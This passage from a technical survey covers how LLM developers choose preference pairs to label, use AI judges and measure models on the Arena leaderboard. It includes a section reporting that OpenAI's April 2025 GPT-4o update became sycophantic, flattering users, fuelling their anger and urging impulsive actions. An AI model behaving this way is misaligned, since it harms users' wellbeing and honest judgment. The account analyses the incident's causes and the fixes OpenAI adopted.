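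The systems also use their labels differently. In online DPO, the policy trains directly on the labelled pair, so the pair has to be both informative and a good example of what to do. With a separate reward model, a label on an odd but informative pair can make the scores of thousands of other responses more accurate, and the policy can train on those responses. This gives the choice of pairs more opportunity to help. The quality of the reward model may matter as well. *RewardUQ* (2026) found that most earlier work on uncertainty in reward models would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. Asghari and colleagues started their reward model from the fine-tuned policy, and the DPO experiments had no separate reward model.

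*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that random pairs are good enough because modern models have already learned so much and their responses are already so informative. This resembles Clarke's finding that selection doesn't help on easy tasks. But it can't fully explain the difference in results, because Asghari and colleagues also used a modern pretrained model as their policy and drew their random pairs from its current responses. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, since the models had similar numbers of parameters, nine billion and seven billion. The amount and variety of data could matter more. Asghari and colleagues had up to 200,000 prompts on topics from coding to creative writing, so their reward model had more left to learn than one trained on 10,000 examples of a single kind.

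These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is the rule, selecting by ensemble disagreement should beat random selection even on the smaller datasets. If the main problem is that DPO trains directly on the labelled pair, the same rule should help only after researchers add a separate reward model. If the tasks were too easy, neither change should make much difference.

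## Experiments on choosing what to label for a fixed dataset

When developers collect all their comparisons offline, the policy doesn't change during collection, so no selection method can benefit from fresher responses. Any advantage over random selection has to come from the choice of pairs.

Researchers test selection rules on a pool of responses for which they already have every label or can produce it on demand. They hide the labels, use a rule to choose which ones to reveal, and train a model on those. Zhao and Jun, for example, revealed labels 50 at a time from a pool of comparisons in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH), and repeated the test on 50 random splits of the pool. Every rule is applied to the same prompts and responses, so differences in the results come from the rules. Some pools contain choices that people made earlier, so researchers can use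 human labels without hiring anyone. But reusing old labels can't show whether the selected pairs take people longer to judge, and the rule can select only pairs that somebody has already labelled.

### Thirty models and one judge

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing which pairs of responses to label, using the same prompts, about 60,000 from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each responded to every prompt, producing a pool of about 1.8 million responses. To vary the responses, the researchers gave each model a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.

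The AI judge, Qwen3 235B, rates each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Judges tend to give too many 5s, so Melikidze and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, a judge that gives 5 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40% produces a rating of 4.6. The response with the higher average rating wins the comparison.

Two of the rules are new, and both look for pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response, somewhere between its lower and upper confidence bounds, and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. Ordinary double Thompson sampling would take the highest both times. DeltaUCB involves no chance. It takes the pair with the largest value of

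$$\sigma\Big(\big[\bar r(x,y_1) + c\,s(x,y_1)\big] - \big[\bar r(x,y_2) - c\,s(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the ensemble's mean score, $s$ its standard deviation and $c$ a multiplier. This is the probability that the first response wins if its score is as high as it plausibly could be and the other's is as low.

The methods choose different pairs from the four responses A to D in the section on selection rules. With $c = 1$, the bounds are 1.9 to 2.1 for A, 1.3 to 3.7 for B, −2.6 to 0.6 for C and −1.6 to 0.9 for D. DeltaUCB compares B with C. DRTS always pairs A or B with C or D, and pairs B with C about half the time. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B. InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, which is C and D.

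Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model, one as a policy with DPO and one as a reward model. They scored the policies on tests of mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, and on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the policy's responses with a reference model's. They scored the reward models on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model, which scored 50.6 as a policy and 29.0 as a reward model.

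| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average rating gap | Policy | Policy, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2 | 1.0 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +2.3 | +1.9 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +12.7 | +8.3 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +12.0 | +6.7 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | +11.1 | +5.2 | +31.8 |
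| Large and small Qwen model | 0 | 1.6 | +13.7 | +7.7 | +10.0 |

The large-gap rules worked much better than the others for tuning a policy with DPO. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, with average judge scores of 4.9 for the winners and 4.6 for the losers, but DPO then taught the policy to avoid responses nearly as good as the ones it was meant to copy. Policies trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the gain, but DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random selection when that benchmark is excluded.

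Reward models benefited much less. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset, about a third fewer than it contains. The large-gap rules' advantage over random selection is also uncertain. In five repeats, DRTS averaged +27.7 and DeltaUCB +28.2, about the same as the single random run. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the active rules separately for policies and reward models, and the repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models. On three other prompt collections, the two rules beat random selection by more than two points in five of six comparisons, so the advantage for reward models is probably real but small. For policies, the repeats confirmed a large gain, with DRTS averaging +11.4 and DeltaUCB +10.1.

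The two uses differ most clearly with InfoMax, which did slightly better than random selection for the reward model but much worse for the policy. Large, recent models gave such consistently good responses that the ensemble's uncertainty about them was usually low, so InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older and less consistent models. These responses can train a reward model to recognise mistakes, but they give a policy few good examples to imitate.

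Much of the policy gain depends on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two related methods that also train the policy directly on pairs. With all 60,000 pairs, random selection gained 12.3 points under IPO, compared with 15.8 for DRTS and 12.6 for DeltaUCB. Under SimPO, random selection gained 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was 1.1 to 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The large-gap rules still approached their best results with far fewer pairs. InfoMax failed under IPO, where accuracy on mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

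The ensemble also had an initial advantage because it used the internal representations of a Skywork reward model already trained on preference data. Melikidze and colleagues expect active selection to be most useful in specialist fields and less common languages, but a developer working in one of these might have no such model. The first selections would then be much closer to random.

### Learning from the difference

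The highest DPO score in the table came from the method that needs no labels. It pairs responses from Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and treats the larger model's response as the preferred one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea and proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than its own.

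The simplest test counted bold section headings. A small Llama model used 5.9 per response on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. These pairs had taught the model to use more headings but set no limit on the number. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in each response had almost no effect.

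The same thing happened with general quality. Geng and colleagues started from the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model with eight billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on Tülu 3's own preference data, which has responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters rated by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Training it instead on pairs of responses from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters raised the average to 63.4, even though the larger Qwen model was only about as good as the model being trained.

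They explain this with a small model of classification. Training on two teachers pushes the student towards the stronger one and away from the weaker one. Both teachers make mistakes, but the difference between them points towards the truth on average. In a model with many parameters, the teachers' mistakes rarely line up with the student's, so the useful part of the push usually outweighs the rest.

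Geng and colleagues found that, across 21 pairings of Qwen models, benchmark scores rose with the average gap in quality between the paired responses until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. In ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs had an average gap of 1.0, yet training on them gave much worse results than training on pairs with a gap of 2.8. The gaps in the two papers aren't directly comparable. Geng and colleagues always counted the larger model as the winner, so pairs in which the smaller model did better lowered their average, while ActiveUltraFeedback counted whichever response the judge rated higher.

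A gap in quality between the two responses isn't sufficient either. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before training. During training, the policy became less likely to produce either response in such a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then trains the policy away from good behaviour. They leave open which properties of a gap matter besides its size.

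### Why a reward model needs closer comparisons

Every implicit reward in DPO starts at zero, so the first updates have a strength of 0.5 whichever response the labeller chooses. If the better response wins 99% of the time, the average push towards it is $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.49$. If it wins 55% of the time, most of the labels cancel out and the average push is 0.05. An easy pair therefore moves an untrained policy about ten times as far in the right direction as a close one.

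A reward model that can tell good answers from terrible ones still has to order responses that are closer in quality, especially for best-of-n ranking, where the choice is usually between several good candidates.

Shen and colleagues tested only reward models. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each generated ten responses to each of 40,000 HH prompts, and an existing reward model labelled the selected pairs. In each round, a selection rule picked 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. A small network then learned to score responses from fixed representations of them. Shen and colleagues measured how well the network ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top-scoring response was.

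Of eight methods, the two based on D-optimal design learned fastest and varied least between runs. Both rules favour moderate reward gaps and pairs that differ from one another in many ways. The other methods included random selection, the 50% rule and a rule that takes the largest predicted gaps. In a two-dimensional illustration, the largest-gap rule kept comparing a few extreme points with many others. Smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules, and allowing comparisons across prompts helped every method, especially the 50% rule. The results appear only as curves, with no single figure for the labels saved.

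Differences between the two studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with DeltaUCB's good reward-model scores. ActiveUltraFeedback requested one label for every prompt, so its labels couldn't be concentrated on a few subjects, and its 30 models produced many kinds of bad answers. The largest-gap rule that Shen and colleagues tested could choose similar pairs repeatedly, and all the responses it compared came from one model. Melikidze and colleagues did not test D-optimal design, so neither study shows which approach is better for reward models on a varied pool.

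Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for the policy directly. They ask how far a policy trained with DPO on $N$ labels falls short of the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Under their assumptions, and with enough labels, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

with high probability, where $C$ is a constant and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. $\Sigma$ describes which parameters the labelled pairs provide information about. $F$ describes how much an error in each parameter changes the policy's probabilities. They also prove that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor, averaged over a range of possible true rewards.

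Suppose there are two parameters, each pair tests only one of them, and an error in the first lowers the policy's quality 100 times as much as an equal error in the second. D-optimal design still gives each parameter half the labels, so the trace is $1/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 2.02$. The best split for the policy gives 91% of the labels to the first parameter, which reduces the trace to 1.21, so the same policy quality takes about 40% fewer labels. However, the second parameter might affect only answers that the policy almost never gives, and a reward model that has to score other models' answers would still need an accurate estimate of it.

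The formula supports choosing different pairs for policies and reward models, but it doesn't imply that large reward gaps are better. Reward gaps aren't part of the formula, so developers can calculate it from the starting policy before anyone labels a pair.

Han and colleagues tested the rule on two language tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. With 175 comparisons, the rule gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary selection, both when it chose prompts and when it chose which two of eight responses to compare. In the second, they used the rule to select half or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in HH and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 judged the model's responses to be better than those from training on an arbitrary subset of the same size. HH contains people's choices, so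 this experiment tests selection with human labels on text, but only against an arbitrary subset and only with at least half the pool labelled.

### Selecting for effect on the policy

Three other methods also aim to choose the data that will most improve a DPO policy. Their results appear to conflict unless one accounts for which model's scores each method uses.

ActiveDPO selects pairs whose gradients differ from those of earlier pairs. Lin and colleagues tested it with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. In each round, each method could choose up to 50 of 3,000 pairs to label. The current policy generated new responses every round, so the pool was not strictly fixed. ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average reward than random selection and two earlier active methods. Lin and colleagues report the gains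 as curves, and in one case the methods ended with about the same reward. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. APO, one of the earlier methods, used old responses while the others received new ones, so the comparison with random selection is fairer than the one with APO.

The other earlier method, APLP, selects the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward, a rule that *Random Is Hard to Beat* later tested. APLP did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that labeling these pairs helps at first, when the implicit rewards are often wrong and a label can correct them, but not once the implicit rewards are mostly right.

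Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of demonstrations and trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. A developer who selects pairs for one model and reuses them for another may therefore lose some of the benefit.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, borrow a measure from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return by its variability. They consider the two updates that a pair could cause, one for each possible answer, and divide the average size of the update by its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the probability that the implicit rewards give the first response of winning. The update has size $(1-p)g$ if the first response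 wins and $pg$ if the second does, where $g$ depends on the pair. If both answers are equally likely, the average is $g/2$, the standard deviation is $|2p-1|\,g/2$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{|2p-1|}$$

The factor $g$ cancels, so the method doesn't have to compute a gradient for every pair. The ratio is 10 when $p$ is 0.55 and 1.25 when $p$ is 0.9. By this calculation, the method is the 50% rule applied to implicit rewards. A second version weights the two answers by $p$ and $1-p$, which changes the numbers but not the order.

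Belakaria and colleagues report win rates up to 5% higher than their baseline's, measured against the responses each dataset marks as preferred. They used less than 18% of the available comparisons in HH and in Stanford Human Preferences, another public dataset. The 5% gain is the best result across several models and datasets, so a typical gain would be smaller.

*Preference variance* is a way to choose prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate several responses to a prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair, and calculate

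$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij} - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that response $i$ beats response $j$. If every prediction is 50%, the variance is zero. If every prediction is 10% or 90%, it is 0.16. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the answers are nearly all alike. A question about how to hack a computer scores high, because some responses refuse and others comply.

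They prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, when the preference predictions come from the policy's own implicit rewards. The bound is loose, since halving it requires the variance to fall to an eighth of its value. It implies that low-variance prompts can contribute little to training, but doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts will contribute much.

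In experiments on four datasets, high-variance prompts led to better policies than random or low-variance ones. They also did better than prompts chosen by reward gap, even with a reward model of only one billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, training on the top 10% of prompts beat training on all of them. UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI judge, though Guo and colleagues describe them as human. The method also needs an existing reward model, and the 10% doesn't include the labels used to train it.

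Belakaria and colleagues' method selects pairs with a predicted preference near 50%, while preference variance selects prompts whose pairs are far from 50%. The two are compatible because the first uses the policy's implicit rewards and the second uses an outside reward model. The best pair for DPO is probably one where a reliable outside model gives one response a much higher score but the policy doesn't yet. The label is then likely to be right, and the update will be strong. This would explain why DRTS and DeltaUCB succeeded with gaps measured by a separate ensemble, while the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which used gaps in the policy's implicit reward, did not. Researchers could test this explanation by running one large-gap rule with each kind of score.

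### Whether a person has to supply the label

DRTS and DeltaUCB made their gains without any new human labels. Melikidze and colleagues checked their judge against human comparisons from AlpacaEval and found 62.7% agreement. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate of about 65% for GPT-4. Both figures are close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on chat responses. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed more often, 72% of the time, but they were comparing summaries, a task less like this one.

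By the rough rule from the section on human labellers, an AI label with 62.7% agreement is worth 0.06 and a human label with 72% agreement is worth 0.19, so three AI labels would be worth about one human label. At the prices given in that section, the AI labels would be far better value.

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, but consistent mistakes don't cancel out. A judge that is wrong about 10% of pairs because it always prefers the more polished answer could in the end produce a worse reward model than a person who makes random mistakes on 17% of pairs.

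A judge with a higher benchmark score can produce worse labels for training. A Skywork reward model scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4 for the judge used by Melikidze and colleagues. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse, so the researchers kept their judge.

For pairs with a built-in gap, even the AI judge may be unnecessary. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, in which the larger model's response was always labeled the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Relabeling therefore did not measurably improve the average, although results on AlpacaEval 2 differed. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for the original Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000.

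These experiments don't measure what people would have added, because neither Melikidze and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues trained matching models on human labels. Measuring that would require people and a judge to label the same pairs separately, and another group of people to compare the resulting models. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, where a label mainly has to identify the correct answer. A judge's labels could produce good scores on these tests and still misrepresent what people want in advice, humour or tone.

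A developer could also send most pairs to an AI judge and only some to people. With 10,000 pairs, a human price of $1 and an AI price of 3 cents, sending a fifth of the pairs to people would cost $2,240 instead of $10,000. This works well only if the pairs that go to people are the ones the judge gets wrong, and the judge's own confidence may not identify them. When Melikidze and colleagues let their judge write out its reasoning before rating, its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing AI labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%, and it put all its probability on a single digit for every rating in 88% of comparisons. A router that relied on confidence would have had little information for choosing which pairs to send to people. Without the reasoning, the judge spread its probability over several digits, which a router could at least use to rank the comparisons by how close they were.

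Even a well-calibrated judge would be confident about pairs on which it has a consistent bias, so a sensible scheme would also have people label a random sample. Which other pairs people should label depends on how the data will be used. The large-gap pairs used for DPO should be easiest for a judge. Human labels are probably most useful for the closer comparisons that improve a reward model, which are harder for the judge.

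### The computing cost of the pool

Selecting responses this way requires generating many more than are used. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating their pool took 600 GPU hours, rating every response took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. They rated everything in advance so that they could compare many selection rules. In normal use, the judge would rate only the two selected responses for each prompt, which would take about 40 GPU hours, and generation would take up most of the GPU time.

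DPO policies trained on 10,000 actively selected pairs could beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. With an AI judge, active selection needs fewer labels but more computing, roughly 112 GPU hours against 80. Generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts takes about 100 GPU hours, and judging and selection add about 12. The random pairs need only two responses per prompt, which take about 40 GPU hours to generate and another 40 to judge. These totals exclude training, which is shorter on the smaller set.

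The balance changes with human labellers. At 45 seconds per comparison, 60,000 pairs take 750 hours to label and 10,000 take 125. If the result held with human labels, about 65 extra GPU hours would save 625 hours of people's time. This estimate excludes the compute needed to find good settings. Melikidze and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours for all their experiments, including failed ones.

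A smaller but varied pool of models would reduce computing costs and keep most of the gain. In this test, DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models. It gained only 1.7 with the 15 largest, because there were too few poor responses to form a contrast, and 7.3 with the 15 smallest. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 9.0 points from a third as many responses. Computing costs would fall by less than two thirds, since that pool keeps the five most expensive models.

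## Preference data in deployed systems and public rankings

In most of the experiments above, the whole reward came from one kind of label. OpenAI combines signals from several sources when it updates the models in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As with InstructGPT, fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, but existing models now write some of the ideal responses. In choosing the reward signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The account doesn't give the weight of each signal, the number of human comparisons behind them or how OpenAI chooses which responses people judge.

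Human comparisons are therefore one input among several, though OpenAI doesn't say which signals come from people, which from AI judges and which from automatic checks. Liu and colleagues treat AI feedback and automatically verifiable rewards as extensions of the standard framework.

Arena, a company whose website ranks models by visitors' votes, describes a different recipe for a reward model used in its own service. It collects comparisons from live votes, trains a single-score model on millions of them, and then uses that model in place of human voters to judge newly released models. Training has to allow for ties, which can mean two good answers or two bad ones, and balance the many old votes against recent ones, because people's preferences change. Arena reports that the model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5. It trained a separate model for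 images on more than three million pairs. Visitors supply these labels while using the site for free, so Arena has less reason to economise on them than a developer who pays labellers by the hour.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April, it was clear from early use that the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

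The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If developers add the user signal with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.4. With a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer leads by 0.4. The user signal may still be right about most other answers. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

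A thumbs-up also differs from a comparison because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Someone who receives a flattering reply has no franker one to compare it with. Comparisons at least show labellers two responses, though labellers can still favour the more flattering one.

OpenAI's fixed tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These were partly the same kind of signal that had trained the update, so the trial could easily miss a fault that users rewarded. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. It then began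 adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting such problems block a release.

The episode is good evidence that users can like a model in a short trial even when its developer would consider its behaviour harmful, but it is much weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also shifted its emphasis from too much weight on short-term feedback in its first account to a combination of changes in its second. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without each change.

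### From votes to scores

Arena also ranks models by what users like, but each voter sees two answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site under that name. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one, declares a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations don't influence it. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

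The first ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, a later paper on the platform, explain that they switched to Bradley–Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. The formula is the one used for reward models, except that each score belongs to a whole model and not to one response. Arena still reports the scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

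$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. Leaving ties aside, Carbon's 7-point lead gives it an expected win rate of 51.0% against Argon. Its expected win rate against the tenth-ranked model, which had 1,501 points, was 53.7%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. The reward gap of 1 between the two answers about South Africa, which gave a probability of 73%, would be about 174 points on this scale.

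It takes many votes to confirm such small leads. In one snapshot of the ranking, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. If the errors are independent, the lead is 4 ± 11 points, and the leader's expected win rate could be between 49% and 52%. If its true win rate were 51%, it would take about 10,000 votes from direct contests alone to put that rate two standard errors above 50%.

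Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In the snapshot, the bottom of the leader's interval was 1,516 and the tops of the next two models' intervals were 1,527 and 1,517, so the leader could rank anywhere from first to third.

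*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of Arena's ranking, because the two were nearly tied. First place alone was therefore very weak evidence that one was better than the other. The result doesn't mean that the ranking as a whole was close to arbitrary, since the researchers picked those two votes for their effect.

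The intervals cover chance variation but not voters' mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs again, checking facts with a search engine and taking three to five minutes for each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement with voters to carelessness or missed factual errors. Voters had given GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%. Voters therefore ranked the models correctly but understated the gap, which on Arena's scale is about 250 points by their votes and 330 to 370 by the students' judgments. In July 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account.

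### Choosing which models meet

Arena can't choose its visitors' prompts, but it can choose which models answer them. Chiang and colleagues already favoured closely matched models, and then proposed an adaptive rule. It selects a pair of models $a$ with probability proportional to the expected reduction in the width of its confidence interval:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a+1}}$$

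Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far, and $\hat\Sigma_{aa}$ is the estimated variance for that pair. If two pairs have the same variance, the rule selects the one with 100 votes about eight times as often as the one with 400.

Selecting some pairs of models more often than others could distort the scores if the models' results don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose a model wins 70% of its votes against one rival and 40% against another. Its average is 55% if it faces them equally often, but 67% if 90% of its votes are against the first. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving each vote a weight inversely proportional to the probability of selecting its pair.

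To test the rule, they fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and then drew artificial votes from the fitted model. Adaptive selection needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random selection. For estimating the models' scores, it needed 16,400 votes, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random selection. Like most of the experiments on language models, this test took its answers from a program, which here followed the Bradley–Terry formula by construction.

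The saving is smaller for scores because each vote on a model helps place it relative to every other model, not just its opponent. Random selection is therefore already efficient if it gives all models a similar number of votes. The choice of opponent also matters little when models have similar scores. In November 2026, a vote between the first- and tenth-ranked models gave 99% as much Fisher information as a vote between two equally rated models.

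The live site doesn't appear to follow the adaptive rule. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave showing new and leading models more often as an example of such an adjustment. The site has to keep its visitors as well as measure models precisely, and visitors probably care more about getting good answers than about seeing the matchups that best improve the measurements.

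### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models. They objected mainly to private testing, in which Arena let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena later said that Meta's public entry had been customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

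Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Arena correctly replied that the difference was statistical noise, but that noise is why picking the best score is misleading. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes make each score more accurate. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

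New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena's voters probably do prefer the second, so a developer who publishes it keeps some advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models, while Singh and colleagues see a risk of fitting models to Arena's voters at the expense of general quality. This risk is similar to over-optimisation against a reward model, but milder, with the voters in place of the reward model. It is unclear how large the gain can get. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another, and Arena points out that the result depends on how much they assumed the versions differ.

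The second complaint was about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its contests, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

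The researchers also tested whether training on Arena data helps. Raising its share of a fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain in the live ranking. The experiment shows that training on Arena's data can improve a model's answers to similar prompts, at least as scored by an AI judge.

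Both sides had something at stake. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had submitted models and thought that Arena showed them too rarely. Arena has since become a large business, and Arena now reports annualised revenue of $100 million. Its policy in October 2026 adopted some of the critics' five recommendations but left private testing largely in place:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
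|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena shares private scores only with the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty quickly | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
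| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes. In July 2025, Arena adopted an improved method of giving less weight to the most frequent contests, which also widened the confidence intervals. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models had received enough votes after release. This addresses scores that are high by chance, but developers can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best.

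### Voters whose standards change

People's standards can shift even when they are judging the same models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

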